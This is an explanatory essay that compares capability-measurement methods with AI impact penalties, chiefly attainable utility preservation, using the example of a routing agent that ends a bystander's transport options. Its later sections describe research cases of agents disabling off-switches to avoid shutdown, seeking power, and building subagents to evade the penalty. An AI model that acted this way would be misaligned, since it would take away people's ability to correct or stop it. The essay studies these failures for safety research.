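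One survey question distinguishes people who choose not to eat certain foods from people who cannot afford them. Respondents say whether they eat fresh meat, chicken or fish at least twice a week, and those who do not must choose a reason. A vegetarian scores the same as a meat eater, while someone who cannot afford these foods scores zero. Questions about holidays and meeting friends work the same way.

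The scoring of these questions treats lack of money as the only real obstacle. Someone who has no time to prepare fresh food is scored as adequately nourished, and someone the council is unlikely to rehouse is scored as able to move home. If an agent added an hour to Bea's journey, leaving her no time to cook, her score would not change. Many other questions are about functionings or feelings, such as how often people use their imagination or whether they have lost sleep over worry.

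Anand and colleagues then tested which indicators were associated with life satisfaction, which respondents rated on a seven-point scale. Using data from 778 people, they dropped the weakest indicators from the full list and kept 17 that were statistically significant at the 5% level. These explained 54% of the variation in satisfaction. For example, each step up the four-point scale for playing a useful part outside work was associated with an extra 0.36 points of satisfaction. Most of the 17 remained significant after controls for income, age, region and personality.

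These figures support the questionnaire less than they seem to. Several questions came from research on mental health, and thinking of oneself as worthless is arguably part of being dissatisfied with life, not a separate lack of capability. One result also had the wrong sign, since people who expected racial discrimination at work were slightly more satisfied, other things being equal. And a person can be satisfied with very few options, which is a large part of why Sen wanted to measure capabilities.

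### Five ratings and a score

ICECAP-A is a much shorter questionnaire, which health economists use to compare treatments and social care. Its developers interviewed 36 people about what mattered in their lives, and then 18 more to settle the wording, according to *A longitudinal assessment of the responsiveness of the ICECAP-A*. The result has five attributes:

- **Stability:** whether someone can feel secure in their life.
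- **Attachment:** whether they can have friends, love and help from other people.
- **Autonomy:** whether they can live independently.
- **Achievement:** whether they can get ahead in the things they do.
- **Enjoyment:** whether they can enjoy themselves.

People rate themselves on each attribute from level 1 (no capability) to level 4 (full capability). Flynn, Huynh and colleagues surveyed a random sample of British adults to turn the ratings into a score (*Scoring the Icecap-A Capability Instrument*, 2013). They obtained interviews at 52% of the eligible addresses, and 413 people gave complete answers.

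Five attributes with four levels each make 1,024 possible profiles, too many to ask about. Each person saw 16 profiles and chose the best and the worst thing about each. For example, someone might pick the independence as best and the lack of love as worst in a profile that combined full independence with no love or friendship. Flynn and colleagues estimated a value for every level from how often people made these choices, and scaled the values so that the lowest profile scores 0 and the highest scores 1.

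| Attribute | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | −0.0008 | 0.1013 | 0.1915 | 0.2221 |
| Attachment | −0.0239 | 0.0964 | 0.1890 | 0.2276 |
| Autonomy | 0.0063 | 0.0836 | 0.1560 | 0.1881 |
| Achievement | 0.0210 | 0.0909 | 0.1588 | 0.1811 |
| Enjoyment | −0.0026 | 0.0693 | 0.1540 | 0.1811 |

A person's score is the sum of five values, one from each row. Someone at levels 2, 1, 2, 3 and 1 scores 0.3172. If losing a bus service lowers a person's autonomy from level 4 to level 3, their score falls by 0.0321. A drop from level 2 to level 1 lowers it by 0.0773, so the score falls more than twice as much for someone who already had little autonomy. Counting the services each person lost would not show this difference.

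*An investigation of the construct validity of the ICECAP-A capability measure* compared the answers of 418 people with their circumstances. Scores differed between health and socioeconomic groups as expected, and they tracked people's sense of freedom slightly more closely than measures of health and happiness did. But they did not differ by how deprived people's local areas were, so ICECAP-A may not detect an agent's effect on a neighbourhood.

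More recent studies have used ICECAP-A to examine the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments removed many options at once. *Braving the waves* covered seven European countries. *Estimating loss in capability wellbeing* asked adults in the UK, Australia and the Netherlands to rate their present capability, then their capability during the restrictions of April 2020, then their capability in February 2020, before the restrictions. Researchers could use the same design to study people affected by an AI agent, but its baseline is life before the pandemic, not a pandemic without lockdown, so any fall in the scores combines the effects of the restrictions with those of the disease.

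ICECAP-A is also too coarse to detect most of Bea's losses, since losing the blue bus would hardly change how independent she feels. People also rate each attribute separately, so their answers do not show which capabilities they could have together. Someone who could have security by staying in a dull job or progress by leaving it, but not both, might truthfully report a high level of each.

### Inferring capabilities from achievements

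Another approach treats a capability as a latent variable, a quantity that nobody observes directly but that affects several things we can observe. Krishnakumar (2007), in *Going Beyond Functionings to Capabilities*, built a statistical model of this kind and estimated it with data on countries across the world. In its simplest form, such a model has two equations:

capability = (effects of its causes) + error

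indicator = λ × capability + error

Each indicator has its own equation of the second kind, in which λ shows how strongly the indicator reflects the capability. Krishnakumar's model also allows capabilities to affect one another. *Estimating Basic Capabilities* (Krishnakumar and Ballon, 2008) applied the approach to Bolivian children and found that their knowledge and living conditions were strongly interdependent.

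Suppose we want to estimate how well people can get around. The indicators might be how often and how far they travel, and the causes might include their health and the distance to the nearest station. If two people rarely go out, but one lives beside a station and the other ten miles from any public transport, the model will give the first a higher estimate. The model can therefore partly distinguish someone who chooses to stay at home from someone who is stuck there.

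This works only if the causes affect what people can do and not what they want to do. If people who love travelling tend to move close to stations, the model will count some of their enthusiasm as capability. Krishnakumar and Chavez-Juarez (2016), in *Estimating Capabilities with Structural Equation Models*, acknowledged that some researchers were sceptical of such models, and tested them on a simulated population. In a simulation, the researcher knows the true capabilities and can compare them with the estimates, but the simulated people may choose more simply than real people do.

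### Counting deprivations

Measuring only serious shortfalls is easier than measuring a whole capability set. *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement* (Alkire and Foster, 2009) presents a way to do this with two kinds of cutoff. One sets the minimum a person needs in each dimension, such as income or schooling. The other sets how many of these shortfalls, weighted by importance, make a person poor.

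*Multidimensional Poverty Measurement and Analysis*, by Alkire, Foster and colleagues, gives an example with four people. A person is deprived if they have an income below 500, have fewer than five years of schooling, are malnourished, or lack improved sanitation. Each deprivation has a weight of 0.25.

| Person | Income | Years of schooling | Malnourished | Improved sanitation | Deprivation score |
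|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 14 | No | Yes | 0 |
| 2 | 300 | 13 | No | No | 0.5 |
| 3 | 400 | 3 | Yes | No | 1 |
| 4 | 800 | 1 | No | Yes | 0.25 |

If the poverty cutoff is 0.5, persons 2 and 3 are poor. The share of people who are poor, H, is 2/4 = 0.5. The average deprivation score among the poor, A, is (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75. The overall measure is

M₀ = H × A = 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375

The deprivation of person 4 does not count, because it is not enough to make that person poor.

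The effect of one more deprivation on M₀ depends on who suffers it. If person 1 loses sanitation, M₀ stays at 0.375, because person 1 is still not poor. If person 2 becomes malnourished, M₀ rises to 0.4375. If person 4 loses sanitation, M₀ rises to 0.5, because person 4 is now poor and both of their deprivations count. Alkire and Foster want to give priority to people with several deprivations, which is sensible for a poverty measure. But an agent that followed M₀ alone could take something important from every comfortable person in a city without raising the score.

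M₀ also does not reflect how severe each deprivation is, so it would not change if person 3's income fell from 400 to 100. A related measure, M₁, multiplies M₀ by the average size of the shortfalls. Person 2's income shortfall, for example, is (500 − 300)/500 = 0.4. M₁ cannot be used with many survey answers, because such proportions do not make sense for them.

Alkire and Foster interpret M₀ as a measure of "unfreedom". But the data usually record what people have achieved, so someone who chooses to fast for a long time could count as malnourished. The problem is small for sanitation, because few people choose to go without it. It would be much larger for commuting, because many people who never cycle could do so if they wished.

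### Who sets the weights

Changing the weights can change who counts as poor even when the total stays the same. Suppose schooling gets half the weight in the example above, and the other three dimensions share the rest equally. Person 2's score falls to one-third, so they no longer count as poor, while person 4's score rises to 0.5, so they now do. M₀ is still 0.375, but a government that used the measure to allocate help would help a different person.

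Nussbaum and Sen disagree about how to choose capabilities. Nussbaum proposes a single list of capabilities for all countries and argues that everyone is entitled to a minimum level of each. Sen prefers to choose capabilities for each context and leave the weights to public reasoning. In a passage that Alkire and Foster quote, Foster and Sen write that this does not require a referendum, but that the weights must "remain open to criticism and chastisement" and have reasonable public acceptance.

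The two positions differ more over trade-offs than over the list. Anand and colleagues cite Alkire's review of some 40 lists of what matters in life, which turned out to be broadly similar. Nussbaum's ten headings are also general enough for different cultures to fill in differently. But setting a minimum level for each capability implies that more of one cannot make up for too little of another.

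Survey values allow that kind of exchange. In the ICECAP-A table, a fall in attachment from level 2 to level 1 lowers the score by 0.1203, and a rise in stability from level 2 to level 4 raises it by 0.1208. A person who lost all capability for love, friendship and support but became fully secure would therefore score slightly higher than before. Some people might accept that exchange for themselves, but it is hard to see why a survey average would justify an agent imposing it on them.

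The average also hides disagreement among respondents. Flynn and colleagues found two groups, 216 who cared most about attachment and 197 who cared most about stability, followed closely by autonomy. The British values may not suit other countries. *Capability wellbeing of parents caring for children with rare diseases*, a study in China, used them because no Chinese values were available, although the Chinese questionnaire had replaced "love/friendship" with "kindness".

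Minimum levels seem safer than survey values for an agent that affects strangers, because the agent does not have to decide how much security makes up for losing one's friends. But the agent can't use them to assess ordinary losses above the minimum, which include most of what could happen to Bea. Someone also has to decide how high to set the minimums.

### When people get used to having less

People who have had few options for a long time may stop wanting the ones they lack. Philosophers and economists call the result an adapted preference, and it can distort any measure that relies on what people report about themselves. If Bea's town has had no trains for 20 years, she may say she can get around perfectly well, because she no longer thinks of visiting the places she cannot reach.

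Some survey results may reflect preferences that people have adapted to their circumstances. Flynn and colleagues found that lonelier respondents gave attachment less weight. These respondents may have learned to do without company, or they may be alone because they never valued it much, and a survey taken at one time cannot show which. The researchers recommend including more people with poor capabilities in future surveys. This would represent them better, but it would also give more influence to any preferences they had adapted.

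Anand and colleagues found that nearly twice as many indicators were linked to life satisfaction among people under 45 as among older people. Falling aspirations might explain part of this difference, but not all, because being able to express feelings was significant only in the older group.

One reply is that adaptation takes time and is rarely complete. A survey soon after a loss should still detect some of its effect, so there is good reason to question bystanders before and shortly after an agent acts. The economist Richard Layard suggests concentrating on conditions that people do not get used to. Anand and colleagues cite evidence that people come to accept reduced mobility as they age, but not pain. They add that we should discount some adaptations, such as the acceptance of discrimination. This seems right, but deciding which adaptations to discount requires a standard from outside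 the survey.

Factual questions avoid part of the problem. Bea's expectations probably affect how she rates her own independence, but they don't affect whether she can reach a hospital within an hour. The Alkire–Foster method can apply fixed cutoffs to such facts, so it can record a deprivation even if the person is content. However, it also counts people as deprived when they understood their options and chose to go without.

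### London and Heidari's two conditions

London and Heidari combine minimum levels with personal goals to say when an AI system's effect on someone is permissible. Their model covers people who never use the system, such as a job applicant whom screening software rejects. It also treats information as a resource, so an agent that kept Bea from learning about a bus could shrink her options even though the bus still ran.

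Let Q be a person's capability set before the system acts, and Q′ the set afterwards. London and Heidari write Q* for the part of Q in which the person reaches the minimum level of every basic capability. They then state two conditions, both necessary for an effect to be permissible:

1. If Q* contained at least one combination of functionings before, it must still contain at least one afterwards.
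2. Take every combination b in Q that no other combination beats, meaning that none is at least as good for all the person's goals and better for one. For each such b, Q′ must contain some b′ that serves every goal at least as well.

The second condition covers only the lasting goals that make up a person's idea of a good life. A passing wish to eat at a particular restaurant does not count, so an agent that books the last table there will usually satisfy both conditions.

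Suppose Bea has two such goals, having time for her family and staying fit. Suppose also that the figures in her original table show how well each journey serves these goals, and that any of the journeys would keep her above the minimum levels. The train scores 10 for time and 0 for fitness, each bus scores 6 and 4, and the bicycle scores 0 and 8.

All four of the routing agent's changes then satisfy the first condition, even the one that leaves only the train. Under the second condition, the agent may end the blue bus, because the red bus serves both goals equally well, but may not make the other three changes. It may not end both buses either, because neither the train nor the bicycle offers the same compromise between time and fitness. Kreps's expected value, by contrast, gave the buses no weight while the train and the bicycle were both available.

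The second condition is very strict. The agent would violate it by replacing the bicycle route with a tram that scored 20 for time and 7 for fitness, even though Bea might gladly accept the exchange. In a large city, almost any change to the network takes away somebody's best way of serving some goal, and London and Heidari do not say how to set priorities between people. The conditions also do not measure the size of a loss, since the agent fails them whether it ends the bicycle route or leaves only the train.

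An agent that applied the scheme would need to know a great deal about every person it affected:

| What the agent needs to know | Example for Bea | Possible source |
|---|---|---|
| Resources within reach | Her money, her bicycle, what she knows about timetables | Household surveys, service records |
| Personal characteristics | Whether she can cycle or climb station steps | Health and disability surveys |
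| Social conditions | Safe roads, her employer's rules on arrival times | Maps, accident records, local people |
| Minimum levels | How much mobility is enough | Law or public debate |
| Lasting goals | How much she values family time and fitness | Bea herself |

The agent would also have to predict how its action would change these things. Existing surveys provide only some of the information it would need. ICECAP-A shows how independent people feel, but not which services make them independent. The Alkire–Foster method can identify who is close to a minimum level, but not what they hope to do with their lives.

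London and Heidari do not currently intend their framework for automated use, which they expect to raise technical and ethical difficulties. Collecting the data could be one of the ethical difficulties. In one of their examples, someone installs a monitoring system to keep an older relative safe, although the relative values privacy more than safety. They class this as unjustified paternalism. An agent that watched everyone in a city closely enough to learn their goals would be open to the same objection.

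The first condition needs much less information. Before ending a service, a routing agent could use disability and transport data to look for places where some residents have no other way to reach work, food or a doctor. The city could then ask those residents what they would do without the service.

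## Attainable utility preservation

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalizes an agent for changing its own ability to pursue goals other than its task. This requires no knowledge of the people the agent affects, whereas London and Heidari's conditions require the agent to know a great deal about every one of them.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced AUP to deal with badly specified tasks. Suppose a factory robot has a slightly wrong reward function and breaks some expensive equipment. Its designers can correct the reward function afterwards, but the robot still can't do what they wanted, because the equipment is broken. Broken equipment gets in the way of many goals. So an agent that stays able to pursue many goals will probably stay able to pursue the right one, even if nobody has told it which one that is.

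### The penalty

The designer gives the agent its task reward R and a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. For each auxiliary reward function i, the agent learns Q-values. Qᵢ(s, a) is the auxiliary reward it could collect by taking action a in state s and then doing its best for that goal from there on. Writing ∅ for the action of doing nothing, the penalty is

penalty(s, a) = Σ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

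The units of the auxiliary rewards are arbitrary, so Turner and colleagues divide the penalty by the total the agent could attain after doing nothing:

scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

adjusted reward = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

The agent then maximizes the adjusted reward instead of R. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty, and a designer with little confidence in R should make λ larger.

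Suppose a robot stands in a corridor between a storeroom and a charging room, and a crate is in its way. It can push the crate aside for a reward of 1, or push it against the storeroom door, which is quicker and earns a reward of 1.2 but permanently blocks the door. One auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the robot spends in the storeroom, and the other gives a reward of 1 for every step in the charging room. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

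A robot that stays in a room forever collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. From the corridor, one step away, that is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, or 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 if the robot first does nothing for a step. If pushing the crate aside adds one step to the storeroom route, the storeroom's Q-value falls to 7.29. The following figures use λ = 0.67.

| Action | Q, storeroom | Q, charging room | Penalty | Penalty ÷ scale | Adjusted reward |
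|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 8.1 | 8.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Push the crate aside | 7.29 | 8.1 | 0.81 | 0.05 | 0.967 |
| Block the storeroom | 0 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 0.5 | 0.865 |

Without the penalty, the robot would block the storeroom. With λ between about 0.44 and 20, it pushes the crate aside instead, and with λ above 20 it does nothing.

The scaling removes only some of the arbitrariness. If we multiply every auxiliary reward by ten, the penalty and the scale both grow tenfold, so their ratio stays the same. But if we add 1 to every auxiliary reward, the penalty stays the same while the scale rises from 16.2 to 36.2, so the scaled penalty for blocking the storeroom falls by more than half. Turner and colleagues also allow the designer to divide by the penalty of some mild action instead, which avoids this problem.

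The agent has to learn the Q-values by trial and error. After each step from state s to state s′, it updates its estimate for every auxiliary goal, and for the adjusted reward too:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received for that goal, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Suppose the robot's estimate is 8, it receives no reward, and its best estimate from the next state is 9. The reward and next state together imply a value of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so with α at 0.5 the estimate moves halfway, to 8.05. Turner and colleagues proved that all these estimates converge under the usual conditions for this kind of learning, even though the adjusted reward changes as the auxiliary estimates improve.

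### Three baselines

The formula compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) used small examples to examine this baseline and two others in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*.

The starting-state baseline, which is the world as it was when the agent was switched on, can make an agent interfere with other people. In one example, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats it, the agent can't return to any state in which the sushi exists. To avoid the penalty for that loss, the agent takes the dish off the belt.

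The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to touch it. But suppose a vase is about to fall off the belt, and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. The vase is broken in the baseline, so the agent is penalised for every step the vase stays whole. It therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to break, which researchers call offsetting.

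AUP uses the stepwise inaction baseline, which is the world that would follow if the agent did nothing at the present step. With this baseline, the agent is penalized for rescuing the vase only once, when it does so, and gains nothing by breaking it later.

This baseline needs a correction for delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole at the next step. By the time it breaks, it would break even if the agent did nothing at that step. Both research groups correct for this by simulating several further steps of inaction from both the state after the action and the baseline state, then comparing the results. Turner and colleagues compare them at a single later step, while Krakovna and colleagues combine the comparisons at all later steps.

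Doing nothing can also be a harmful default. Krakovna and colleagues describe a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. The crash would spill coffee in the car anyway, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling it.

Some offsetting is desirable too. Naiff and Goel give the example of a robot that opens a door on its way to fetch groceries and should close it again. Under the stepwise baseline, the robot gets no credit for closing the door. Similarly, if a routing agent closed Bea's bicycle route for a day's repairs, AUP would treat the reopening as a second change and penalize it about as much as the closure.

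### Gains as well as losses

AUP penalizes the agent for both gains and losses in its ability to pursue its auxiliary goals. Turner and colleagues included gains to discourage the agent from resisting shutdown. An agent can collect no reward after its designers switch it off, so disabling the off-switch raises its Q-values compared with doing nothing. A penalty on losses alone would not apply to that increase.

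Even the full penalty can be too small unless the agent looks several steps ahead. Suppose the designers will switch the agent off unless it disables the switch within two steps, and the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. With γ at 0.996, staying on forever is worth 250. Doing nothing at the first step is still worth 249, because the Q-value assumes that the agent will then pursue the auxiliary goal optimally, by disabling the switch at the second step. The penalty for disabling it at the first step is therefore only 1. If each first action is instead followed by several steps of inaction before the Q-values are compared, the agent is on in one case and off in the other, so the penalty is large.

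Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalizing gains discourages an agent from improving things. The reason for accepting this drawback applies to the agent's own abilities but not to Bea's options, since a new tram that she is free to ignore rarely harms her.

### Relative reachability as a special case

Krakovna and colleagues had proposed a similar measure shortly before AUP. The reachability of state y from state x, written R(x; y), is 1 if the agent is already in y, and shrinks by a factor of γ for each step the agent needs to get there. If y is two steps away and γ is 0.9, it is 0.81. If the agent can never get to y, it is 0. Relative reachability is the average loss of reachability over all the states in the world:

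d(s; b) = (1/N) × Σ max( R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0 )

Here s is the current state, b is the baseline state, and the sum covers all N states y. An action that lengthens the path to a state from two steps to five adds 0.81 − 0.59 = 0.22 to the sum, while an action that makes that state unreachable adds 0.81.

A simpler penalty would measure only whether the agent can return to the baseline state. But that penalty reaches its maximum after any irreversible act, so an agent that has broken one vase can break a hundred more without increasing the penalty. Averaging over all states avoids this problem.

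We can get relative reachability from AUP by changing the auxiliary goals and the treatment of gains. The designer gives the agent one auxiliary goal for each state, which pays 1 on reaching that state and nothing afterwards, and penalizes only losses. Krakovna and colleagues write both measures in one form:

d(s; b) = Σ wᵢ × f( Vᵢ(b) − Vᵢ(s) )

Vᵢ is how well the agent could do at goal i, wᵢ is the weight of that goal, and f determines how a change in Vᵢ is counted. In relative reachability, f ignores gains, and in AUP, f is the absolute value. The paper suggests that designers could give more weight to the states people value, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback. It also notes that computing relative reachability exactly is impractical outside tiny worlds because it requires comparing every pair of states.

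### Five gridworld tests

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in 2019 on five gridworlds, which are small worlds of squares where an agent can move one square at a time or stay put. Each one tempted the agent into a particular mistake:

- **Options:** pushing a crate into a corner, where the agent can't get it out again.
- **Damage:** bumping into a person who is pacing back and forth.
- **Correction:** disabling an off-switch to avoid shutdown.
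- **Offset:** rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then putting it back.
- **Interference:** stopping a pallet that is on its way to a person.

The agent earned 1 for completing its task. If it made the mistake, the researchers took 2 off a performance score that the agent could not observe. Episodes lasted at most 20 steps. Each of the 30 auxiliary reward functions gave every state a random value between 0 and 1. γ was 0.996 and λ was 0.67. A "model-free" AUP agent, which had no model of its world, learned over 6,000 episodes and acted at random for the first 4,000. The other AUP agents planned nine steps ahead, using the auxiliary values it had learned and a perfect model of the world.

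| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Model-free AUP | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
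| AUP, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The failures mostly follow from the design choices already described. The agent with the starting-state baseline stopped the pallet, and the one with the inaction baseline put the vase back. The agents penalized only for losses disabled the off-switch. So did the model-free agent, because it compared only one step at a time.

Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and penalized gains too. If they were right, these results are stronger evidence for AUP's baseline and its treatment of gains than for its random goals. Krakovna and colleagues' tests also support the baseline, since both measures led agents to the desired behaviour in the sushi, vase and crate worlds when used with stepwise inaction.

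The weight λ matters a lot. When the agent reaches its goal, the episode ends and it can collect no more auxiliary reward, so the penalty equals the scale and the adjusted reward is 1 − λ. With λ above 1, the agent never finished its task by reaching the goal. The number of auxiliary goals mattered less, since about five random ones were enough in Options. Turner and colleagues took this to suggest that an act that hurts one goal usually hurts many.

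We learn little from these tests about other people's options. The person in Damage was a moving object in the grid, and the random rewards depended on where every object was, so the agent avoided the person for the same reason it kept the crate out of the corner.

### SafeLife

Wainwright and Eckersley described a much harder set of tests in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), with billions of states rather than the dozens in the gridworlds. They judged that AUP needed further research before it could work in large, changing environments. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns reward for creating or removing cells of certain colours. Its side effects are the changes it causes to green cells, which do not affect its reward.

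*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) adapted AUP to these tests by using only one auxiliary reward, because giving each of billions of states its own random reward would have made the Q-values far too hard to learn. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into a single number, which served as the auxiliary reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning how to increase that number, followed by 3.9 million steps learning its task with the penalty.

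The table compares AUP with PPO, a standard learning algorithm used here without a penalty. "Still" worlds change only when the agent acts. In the last task, new yellow cells appear at random.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of PPO's | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, still world, few green cells | 28% | Higher than PPO's |
| Remove cells, still world | About 75% | About the same |
| Create cells, still world, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
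| Create cells, changing world | 39% | 111% of PPO's |

A cruder method penalized the agent for every cell that differed from its starting state. It prevented more side effects than AUP in two of the still worlds, but the agent earned less reward. In the changing world, this agent wandered and usually earned no reward.

One auxiliary reward worked better than four or eight. This surprised the researchers because extra rewards had helped in the gridworlds. They suspect that destroying a pattern makes most goals harder to achieve, so a single goal is often enough to detect the damage. When they raised λ too far, the agent stopped moving. The main comparisons used the same worlds for training and testing. When every episode took place in a new world, side effects tended to increase but stayed below PPO's.

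These results show that the method can work beyond toy examples. But the score measures how much the agent disturbs the green cells, and since nobody in SafeLife uses those cells, it doesn't measure any loss of options for others.

### Work that builds on AUP

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of the penalty but replaces the Q-values with scores from overseers, such as smaller AI models, and adjusts λ while the agent works.

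Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, published in February 2026, uses AUP to help make an agent "corrigible", meaning that it lets people correct it or shut it down. The agent has five objectives, in order of priority: wait for human approval, keep the off-switch working, tell the truth, have a low impact, and do its task. Nayebi gives each objective enough extra weight that gains on the task can't make up for disobedience. The low-impact objective is a version of AUP for agents that are unsure what state the world is in:

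penalty = (1/k) × Σ | E∅[uᵢ] − E[uᵢ] |

Each of the k functions uᵢ scores the state of the world between 0 and 1. E is the score the agent expects after acting, and E∅ is the score it expects after doing nothing. If one function is 1 when the off-switch works and 0 when it doesn't, an action that lowers the probability of the switch working from 1 to 0.7 adds 0.3 to the sum.

Nayebi proved that, in a single-round model, an agent with these priorities waits for approval and leaves the off switch working. Nayebi also put an upper limit on the probability of violations over many rounds. This approach protects one important option people have, turning the agent off. It could protect others if someone wrote a suitable function for each, but the designers would then have to know which options people need.

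*From Emergence to Reversibility* (November 2026) notes that AUP protects a single agent's future options, and calls for theory that would protect a supervisor's ability to intervene when there are many agents. That theory would need a further extension to cover bystanders, because they don't supervise the agents.

### When Bea's loss costs the agent nothing

The routing agent can take away Bea's journeys without any loss to itself if, for example, its auxiliary goals are about parking its repair vans at various depots. Closing the bicycle route doesn't affect where it can send the vans, so the penalty is exactly zero. The same is true of the other three changes.

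The designers may have chosen the wrong auxiliary goals, so suppose we give the agent four better ones. Each gives a reward of 1 for every step that one of Bea's services runs. With γ at 0.996, each goal has a value of 250 while all the services are running, and the scale is 1,000. The penalty now depends on whether the agent could restart a service after ending it. The table gives the penalty divided by the scale.

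| Change | Goals about vans | Goals about services, agent can restart them | Goals about services, closure is permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the blue bus | 0 | 0.001 | 0.249 |
| End the bicycle route | 0 | 0.001 | 0.249 |
| End the train | 0 | 0.001 | 0.249 |
| Leave only the train | 0 | 0.003 | 0.747 |

If the agent can restart a service with one command, it incurs almost no penalty for ending that service. Each Q-value is calculated as if the agent would then pursue the auxiliary goal as well as it could, which would mean restarting the service at once. But the agent will carry on with its own task and leave the service closed. Bea can't send the command, so she may be without a bicycle route for years.

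No other choice of auxiliary goals would help much. Turner and colleagues proved that if an agent can get from one state to another and back, and the longer of the two trips takes k steps, the two states differ in value by at most

(1 − γᵏ) / (1 − γ)

for any goal with rewards between 0 and 1. When k is 1, this limit is 1, out of a possible 250. They count this leniency as an advantage, since an agent should be free to move a crate that it can put back. But it is an advantage for bystanders only if the agent does put things back.

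When closures are permanent, AUP ranks Bea's losses in the same order as the counting rule, so losing the blue bus gets the same penalty as losing the train. The penalty can also be large when nobody loses anything. If the agent gave residents a veto over closures, it would be penalized for becoming less able to pursue many of its auxiliary goals, even though Bea's options would be safer.

### Do harmful plans need power?

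Turner's broader reason for expecting AUP to protect people is the catastrophic convergence conjecture. Roughly, it holds that when the best plan for an AI system's goal is catastrophic for people, this is usually because the plan gains power by taking resources or control that people need. If an agent is penalized for every gain in power, it has much less reason to follow such a plan, and nobody has to tell it what people want.

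A reader's comment on *Human values are complicated and fragile* pointed out that the conjecture is ambiguous. Its wording suggests that goals which conflict with ours usually lead to catastrophe. Turner meant the weaker claim that if the best plan for such a goal is catastrophic, the reason is power-seeking, unless the goal is to cause harm for its own sake.

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, supports part of this reasoning with theorems. In a range of mathematical models, the best plan for most reward functions keeps the agent's options open and avoids shutdown. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, raises five challenges to such theorems and to the case for existential risk based on them. Turner acknowledges that the thesis offers no method that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power.

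Even if the conjecture is true, it covers only catastrophes. The routing agent already controls the transport network, so it can end the bicycle route without gaining any power. Most harm that agents do to bystanders is probably like this. A limit on new power does not stop an agent from making many people slightly worse off by using its existing abilities carelessly.

### Power among several agents

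AUP would protect people better if an agent's power and theirs always moved in opposite directions. Stavrianos, in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, a project that Turner supervised, proved a result about when this happens. A player's power is the best reward the player could get, given the strategies of the others, averaged over the goals the player might have. In a constant-sum game, the players' rewards always add up to the same total c, so one player can gain only if others lose. Stavrianos proved that in such a game

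power₁ + power₂ + … ≥ c

with equality exactly when the players are at a Nash equilibrium, where each is already doing as well as possible given what the others do.

For example, suppose two players each show one side of a coin. One wins 1 if the sides match, and the other wins 1 if they differ. If both always show heads, the first player wins, but the second could win by switching to tails, so each has a power of 1 and the total is 2. If both choose at random, neither can expect more than 0.5, and the total falls to 1. As people play better, they leave each other fewer mistakes to exploit.

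One commenter found the result obvious, since playing well in such a game leaves less for everyone else. Turner replied that the result had been a surprise, because the natural guess was that the players' total power is always the same.

The result gives bystanders limited protection. Bea and the routing agent aren't playing a constant-sum game, because the agent gains nothing when she loses her bicycle route. Even in a constant-sum game at equilibrium, holding the agent's power fixed protects only everyone else's total power. If the agent has 0.2, Bea 0.5 and Carl 0.3, the agent could take 0.4 from Bea and give it to Carl without changing its own power.

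Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, measured the relationship by simulation. They placed a "human" and an "AI" in a maze of 31 squares and gave them unrelated random goals. The human learned first. The researchers then fixed its behaviour and let the AI learn how to act in its presence. For every pair of positions, they calculated how well each could expect to do on average over the random goals, and then how closely the two figures were correlated:

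| | Can share a square | Cannot share a square |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four correlations are negative, so positions that were good for the AI tended to be bad for the human, even though their goals were unrelated. When the two could not share a square, the far-sighted AI had the most power where it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor. AUP would penalize the AI for moving into such a position, because the move would increase its power.

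But the correlations are fairly weak. Squaring them shows that a straight-line relationship with the AI's power accounts for only 10% to 29% of the variation in the human's power. When the two could share a square, the AI's power hardly depended on where the human was. So if the AI had been able to move the human into a dead end, its own power would have barely changed, and it would have received almost no penalty. Real people would also adapt to the AI, which the simulated human had no chance to do.

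### Helper agents

AUP can fail even at limiting power, because an agent might build a second agent to act for it. Stuart Armstrong raised this objection in *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful*. The penalty depends on what the original agent can do, so the second agent could become very powerful and the penalty would stay small, as long as the second agent kept the original's measured abilities roughly the same. People would then face a powerful system that the measure does not cover.

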